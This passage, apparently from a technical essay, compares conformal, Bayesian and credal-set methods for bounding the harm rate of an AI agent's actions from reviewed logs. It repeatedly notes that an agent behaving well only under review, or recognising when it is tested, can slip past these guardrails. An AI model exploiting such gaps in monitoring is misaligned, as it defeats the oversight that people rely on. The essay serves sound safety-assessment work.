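To keep the risk at 1% for every distribution in the set, the company has to calibrate for about 0.16%. With 1,000 labelled actions, the guardrail must then block all 50 harmful ones, whereas a 1% calibration target would let it approve nine. This is tolerable for moderate targets. For a target of one in a million, the same distance raises the bound to about 1,600 times the target.

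At a divergence of 0.01, a statistician who knew both distributions would need about 300 deployment actions to expect odds of 20 to one in favour of the right one. A company that monitors its agent's actions could therefore make a reasonable case for a radius of about 0.01, at least for shifts that it knows how to recognise. But to keep a risk of one in a million below two in a million, the radius would have to be about 0.0000004. Equally strong evidence at that divergence would take about eight million actions, more than the three million harmless ones that would bound the risk directly.

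Cauchois and colleagues suggest estimating the distance from the calibration data by searching for large groups of cases on which the model does much worse than average. This makes sense if future shifts are about as large as the current differences between groups. The method still relies on the future resembling the past, but in the size of changes rather than in the cases themselves.

The choice of distance also determines which events the set rules out. If the calibration distribution gives an event zero probability, so does every distribution at a finite Kullback-Leibler divergence from it. A set defined by this divergence can therefore include worse mixtures of known harms, but not new kinds of harm. Total variation allows new harms, but the whole distance is then added to the risk. Audited assumptions are easier to check. A company can investigate whether more than 5% of its invoices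 are forged, but it can't look up the divergence between this month's actions and next month's.

### Stating only part of a prior

Safety engineers have used a related method for software since before the current interest in AI. Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference because experts can rarely justify a complete prior. An expert may be able to defend a statement such as "I am 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000", but not the shape of the distribution on either side of that limit. The result of the method is the worst conclusion that follows from any prior in the credal set, which contains every prior consistent with the statement.

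Suppose the expert has confidence $1-x$ that the rate is at most $y$ and there are no test results yet. The worst prior puts all of that confidence at exactly $y$ and the remaining $x$ on certain failure. The probability that the next use fails is then at most

$$(1-x)\,y + x = x + y - xy.$$

An expert who believes that a system's failure probability is at most one in 10,000 needs to be 99.91% confident in that belief to claim a failure probability of one in 1,000. The same formula applies to an audited world model. If the proof gives a harm bound of one in a million but there is a 1% chance that the auditors missed something important, the company can claim a bound of only about 1%. Claiming one in a million would take more than 99.9999% confidence in the model. No team of auditors could honestly report that much confidence in a model of customers and criminals.

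Harmless test results greatly lower the worst-case probability of harm because they are evidence against high harm rates. Suppose an expert at the company is 95% confident that the agent's harm rate is at most 0.0001. Before any testing, the worst-case probability that the next action is harmful is about 0.05. It falls to 0.0003 after 100 harmless actions and to 0.000102 after 10,000. It never falls below 0.0001, however many harmless actions follow, because one prior consistent with the expert's statement puts the whole 95% at exactly that rate. A lower limit would require a stronger statement from the expert.

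In 2019 Zhao, Strigini and colleagues applied the method to the question of how far driverless cars must drive without a death, for which RAND's binomial calculation gave 275 million miles. Suppose an expert starts with some confidence that the cars are at least ten times safer than human drivers. The worst prior places all the remaining probability just above the human death rate, where it is hardest to rule out. The miles needed before every permitted prior gives at least 95% probability to "no deadlier than humans" are then:

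| Prior confidence that the cars are ten times safer | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 90% | 76 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 10% | 520 million |

With 90% confidence, the engineering argument replaces almost three quarters of the driving. With 50%, the company would have to drive further than in the binomial calculation, in return for a direct statement about the probability that these particular cars are safe enough. A single death would reduce the worst-case confidence to zero, because one of the permitted priors puts all the favourable weight on a death rate of zero, which a death rules out. To avoid this, the expert also has to state a lowest credible death rate.

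Conservative Bayesian inference uses partial knowledge without overstating it, and the expert's statement is short enough for others to dispute. But in this form the credal set covers only uncertainty about a single constant rate and assumes independent trials, so it excludes the possibility of an agent that behaves well only under review.

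## What do the three approaches say about the same evidence?

Reviewers have checked 10,000 of the agent's actions and found no harm. Most of the credal sets described so far need an expert or an audited model as well as this log, but one well-known credal model needs only the counts. In *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, Peter Walley considered a closed bag of marbles of unknown colours and asked what we can infer about the next draw from a few earlier ones.

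His imprecise Dirichlet model starts as if someone had already made $s$ imaginary draws and forgotten the results. (A Dirichlet distribution is a prior over the proportions of several categories.) Each way of dividing the imaginary draws among the colours gives one prior, and the credal set contains all of them. If $a$ of the company's $n$ reviewed actions were harmful, the probability that the next one is harmful lies between

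$$\frac{a}{n+s} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{a+s}{n+s}.$$

The lower figure counts every imaginary action as harmless, and the upper figure counts them all as harmful. Before any review, the range is 0 to 1. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, suggests an $s$ of 1 or 2, and the table uses 2.

| Method | Probability that the next action is harmful | 95% upper limit on the harm rate | Probability that the next 10,000 actions are all harmless |
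|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal floor | 0.00010, averaged over possible logs | None | None |
| Exact binomial | None | 0.00030 | At least 5%, with 95% confidence |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.00010 | 0.00030 | 50% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.00005 | 0.00019 | 71% |
| Imprecise Dirichlet, $s=2$ | 0 to 0.00020 | 0.00047 | 25% to 100% |

The conformal floor, 1/10,001, is the lowest risk target the log can support without blocking everything. The binomial 95% describes how often the method would be right over many logs. The two Bayesian rows are degrees of belief, given this log and one prior. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for someone with no information, puts more weight on rates near 0 and near 1, so it gives lower figures after a clean record. The last row gives the range over all the priors in Walley's set. Its 95% limit is the highest from any of those priors.

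### Why the numbers nearly agree

A clean log multiplies the prior weight of each harm rate $p$ by $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. At a rate of 0.001 that factor is about 0.00005, so only rates well below 0.001 keep much weight. Priors with a similar shape in that range therefore lead to similar conclusions.

A Bayesian who starts as if she had already seen one harmful action and no harmless ones reproduces two of the figures exactly. After the clean log, her probability that the next action is harmful is 1/10,001, which is the conformal floor, and her 95% limit is the binomial bound. Bernard credits a 1964 paper by Thatcher with showing that frequentist upper limits for future cases match those from this prior, while lower limits match those from the opposite prior, which starts with one harmless action and no harmful ones. No single prior matches both limits, but these two priors are the extremes of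 Walley's set with $s=1$.

Bernard also proves that the usual one-sided tests and the usual "objective" priors fall between these extremes. For eight successes in ten trials, the p-value for the hypothesis that the success rate is at most one half ranges from 1.1% to 5.5%, depending on when the experimenter planned to stop and how she counts ties. The standard Bayesian probabilities of the hypothesis lie in the same range.

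The agreement is weak evidence that any of the figures is right, because every method in the table treats the next action as one more draw from the same source. The methods also stop agreeing over longer periods. It is impossible to tell from the log whether the rate is 0.00001 or 0.0001, and that difference determines whether the next 10,000 actions are likely to be clean. The last column therefore runs from 5% to 71% for methods that gave nearly the same bound.

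### How much the log can teach

Walley wanted conclusions that don't depend on how people classify outcomes. Suppose the company's reviewers use ten labels, one for harmless actions and nine for kinds of harm. A prior that is uniform over the ten proportions gives a probability of harm of 9/10,010, or 0.0009, which is nine times the probability with two labels and the same log. Walley's model gives 0.0002 either way.

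However, the 0.0002 depends on $s$. The colleague with a prior centred on 1% holds it as firmly as if she had seen 1,010 actions, so her prior isn't in a set with $s=2$. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) found $s=2$ too small for rare events. In its example, a system has four redundant components, and an analyst puts the share of failures that involve exactly three of them at 1.5% at most. After 36 failures with no such case, that limit falls below 0.1% if $s=2$. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly suggest asking how many uneventful observations it would take to halve the upper probability, and using that number as the largest $s$. If the company's engineers answered 1,000 and set no prior limit on the harm rate, the upper probability after the clean log would be 9%.

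*Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani, 2005) proves that if reviewers have any chance of recording a harmful action as harmless, Walley's upper probability of harm stays at 1 after any number of harmless labels. This happens because Walley's set includes priors under which every action is almost certainly harmful, and under those priors reviewer error would explain all 10,000 harmless labels. The company can fix this by leaving out the most extreme priors. If reviewers miss 10% of harms and the expected share of harmful actions is at most 99% under every prior, the upper probability falls back to about 0.0002. The binomial bound doesn't need this kind of fix, and the same 10% miss rate raises it only from 0.00030 to 0.00033.

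### A kind of action that nobody has reviewed

Now suppose the agent starts signing contracts for the first time, and contracts make up 1% of its actions. The binomial and conformal formulas use only the counts in the log, so they return the same figures as before, although the true risk could now be above 1%. If the company calibrates each kind of action separately, it has no contracts to calibrate on, so the binomial bound for contracts is 1 and a conformal guardrail blocks them all. The company gets this useful warning only if someone has made contracts a separate group.

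A Bayesian model with a single harm rate for all kinds of action gives no warning either. With a separate uniform prior for contracts, the probability that the first one is harmful is 50%. A hierarchical model treats the kinds of action as related, so its estimate falls between these two. Deliu and Liseo (2025), in *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction*, mention that such models are used in official statistics, where small areas with few observations "borrow strength" from the others.

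The log gives the company little evidence about contracts. Suppose it covers five kinds of action, all of them safe, and that the six kinds including contracts are exchangeable. The company then has five cases for judging whether contracts are safe, instead of 10,000. The probability that the first five kinds are safe and contracts are not could be as high as 1/6.

If Bengio and colleagues' guardrail gives enough prior weight to a theory under which signing contracts causes harm, its harm bound for contracts is high, because nothing in the log counts against that theory. The guardrail then blocks contracts, even if nobody has marked them as a new group.

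Walley's model gives 0 to 1 for contracts alone, and still gives 0.0002 for actions in general. Coolen and Augustin, in *Learning from multinomial data*, offer an alternative that assumes nothing about how many categories exist. It distinguishes new categories that someone has described from those that nobody has, which could help a company that knows about contracts but not what the agent will try next.

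### A more capable replacement

Suppose instead that the company replaces the agent with a more capable one. The old log is a sample of the previous agent's behaviour, but the binomial and conformal formulas don't account for which agent produced it, so applying them to the old log still gives 0.0003 and 0.0001. A valid bound for the new agent requires a random sample of its own actions.

A Bayesian can use the old log but give it less weight. If the company counts each old action as a hundredth of a new one, the log counts as 100 actions, and with a uniform prior the 95% limit is 2.9%. The company can't use the old log to justify choosing a hundredth over a tenth or a thousandth.

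*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes conservative Bayesian work by safety engineers on systems that replace older ones or move to a new environment. If the new agent did no harm in its tests, the worst-case probability of harm would fall quickly, as in the earlier example of the expert's partial prior. But a more capable agent may be better at recognising when it is being reviewed, in which case those tests would be weak evidence about its other actions.

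Once harms occur, a credal set can show that the new agent differs from the old one. Suppose the company starts from the old agent's range of 0 to 0.0002 and isn't sure whether the old record should count for 10 actions or 10,000. If the new agent's first 1,000 actions are harmless, the range becomes 0 to 0.00018. If ten of them are harmful, it becomes 0.0009 to 0.0099, about 50 times as wide. Troffaes and colleagues interpret the extra width as a sign of conflict between the prior and the data. With a fixed weight of 10,000, the same ten harms would give a range of 0.0009 to 0.0011, and the company would see no sign of the conflict.

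### What each approach depends on

| | Coverage guarantee | Bayesian harm bound | Credal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Reviewed and future actions are exchangeable | The true theory is on the list, with enough prior weight | The set contains the true distribution |
| Can data check it? | Data can reveal large shifts, but not tiny ones or future ones | Data can show that every theory predicts badly, but rarely that they all misjudge a rare harm | Audits can check known mechanisms and data can check everyday predictions, but both can miss a rare harm |
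| If it is false | The bound stays the same while the risk rises | The bound can settle on a false theory and stay too low | The bound can be too low, with no sign of it |
| Per action or on average? | On average over actions | Per action, with 95% probability over histories | Per action, unless the set comes from conformal calibration |
| Data needed for a limit of $p$ | About $1/p$ cases, or $3/p$ for 95% confidence | About $10/p$ harmless cases with 1,024 equally weighted theories, fewer if other evidence separates them | None if experts vouch for the set, and about $s/p$ for Walley's model |

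### A Bayesian score with a conformal threshold

The company can combine the approaches by using a Bayesian predictor for the guardrail's risk score and conformal risk control to set the threshold. Suppose the predictor's estimates are all ten times too low. A guardrail that compared them with a 1% tolerance would approve actions with a real risk of nearly 10%. A conformal threshold would be ten times lower, so the guardrail would approve the same actions as it would with correct estimates, because only the order of the estimates matters. If the predictor also ranks the actions badly, the guardrail blocks more harmless ones, but the average risk stays below the target as long as the cases are exchangeable.

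The company can fit the predictor on separate data, or use full conformal prediction, which lets it use all its reviewed actions for both fitting and calibration. With full conformal prediction, the company adds the new action to the log with the label "harmful", refits the Bayesian model, and compares the probabilities it assigns to the actions' labels. If at most 1% of the labels, counting the new one, have a probability no higher than the new one's, the guardrail rejects "harmful" and approves the action. The probability that an action is both harmful and approved is then at most 1%.

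This requires a score that doesn't depend on the order of the cases. *CBMA* (2025) explains that the usual Bayesian score qualifies because the posterior is computed by multiplying the prior by one factor for each case, in any order. Bengio and colleagues' second bound allows theories in which the agent changes over time, so its posterior does depend on order. A company that wanted to use such theories would have to fit them on separate data. Refitting for each new action is also slow, and *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) avoids most of that work by reusing samples from a single posterior.

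The conformal step can also make the guardrail too permissive. After a clean log, the algorithm picks the loosest threshold, and the guardrail approves even an action that the predictor gives a 90% probability of causing harm. The company can prevent this by having the guardrail approve an action only if its score passes the conformal threshold and its Bayesian harm bound is within the tolerance. The Bayesian check can only remove approvals, so the conformal limit on average risk still holds, even if the predictor is missing a theory. If the Bayesian assumptions hold, the bound on each action holds too, even if the mix of actions shifts. An agent that behaves well only under review can still get past both checks if the predictor gives too little weight to the theory that it behaves this way.

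### Calibrated Bayes

Statisticians tried to combine the two schools long before conformal prediction. George Box argued in 1980 that scientists need Bayesian methods to estimate quantities within a model and frequentist tests to find out whether the model is wrong. Donald Rubin argued in 1984 that applied Bayesians should care how often their statements are true, and described how to compare real data with data simulated from the fitted model. In 2006 Roderick Little called this position calibrated Bayes and proposed it as a common framework.

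Box's check uses the probability of the observed data under the model and the prior together. Under the colleague's prior, centred on a harm rate of 1%, a clean log of 10,000 actions has a probability of about four in 100 billion. Her 95% bound of 0.0014 follows correctly from her prior, but such a low probability suggests that this agent is unlike the ones she has seen before and that she should reconsider the prior.

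Rubin's check can expose a bad model of how harms occur. Suppose the log had contained ten harmful actions, all on one of its 100 days. If harms were independent and each day equally busy, only about one in $10^{18}$ simulated logs with ten harms would have them all on the same day. The statistician would then look for a model in which harms cluster. With a clean log, the check reveals no problem, since about half of the simulated logs are also clean.

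In calibrated Bayes, the statistician improves the model, whereas a conformal threshold corrects the model's decisions without changing the model. Improving the model takes more work, but unlike a threshold, it can help with particular cases. Regulators can also require Bayesian and frequentist methods together. Deliu and Liseo point out that the US Food and Drug Administration requires explicit frequentist error control in clinical trials even when their design is Bayesian.

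### Testing combined with an engineering argument

A company could also combine its test results with other reasons to think the agent is safe. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general formula for conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor can use evidence such as code analysis, the quality of the development process or a good record elsewhere to state the probability that the failure rate lies in each of several ranges. The formula also covers test records that include failures.

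Suppose the company's assessor is 50% confident that the harm rate is at most 0.00001 and 95% confident that it is at most 0.0001. After the clean log of 10,000 tests, the worst-case probability that the next action is harmful is about 0.00004, less than half the figure from the uniform prior. The worst prior consistent with the assessor's confidence levels puts the remaining 5% at a harm rate of about 0.00014, because a much lower rate would add less risk and a much higher one would probably have caused harm during the tests.

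Salako and Muhammad stress that such conservatism is relative to the claim being assessed. The worst prior for the next action isn't the worst for the next 10,000 actions, so the assessor must redo the calculation for each claim. They also cite earlier results showing that small departures from independent trials can matter a lot.

Bayat and Jungers's vehicle controllers combine testing and argument in another way, with a proof for the controller and conformal calibration for the translated specification. The proof relies on a model of the vehicle and needs no past cases. If that model is wrong, the proven guarantee may not hold in practice, and the calibration, which doesn't need the model, doesn't cover that error.
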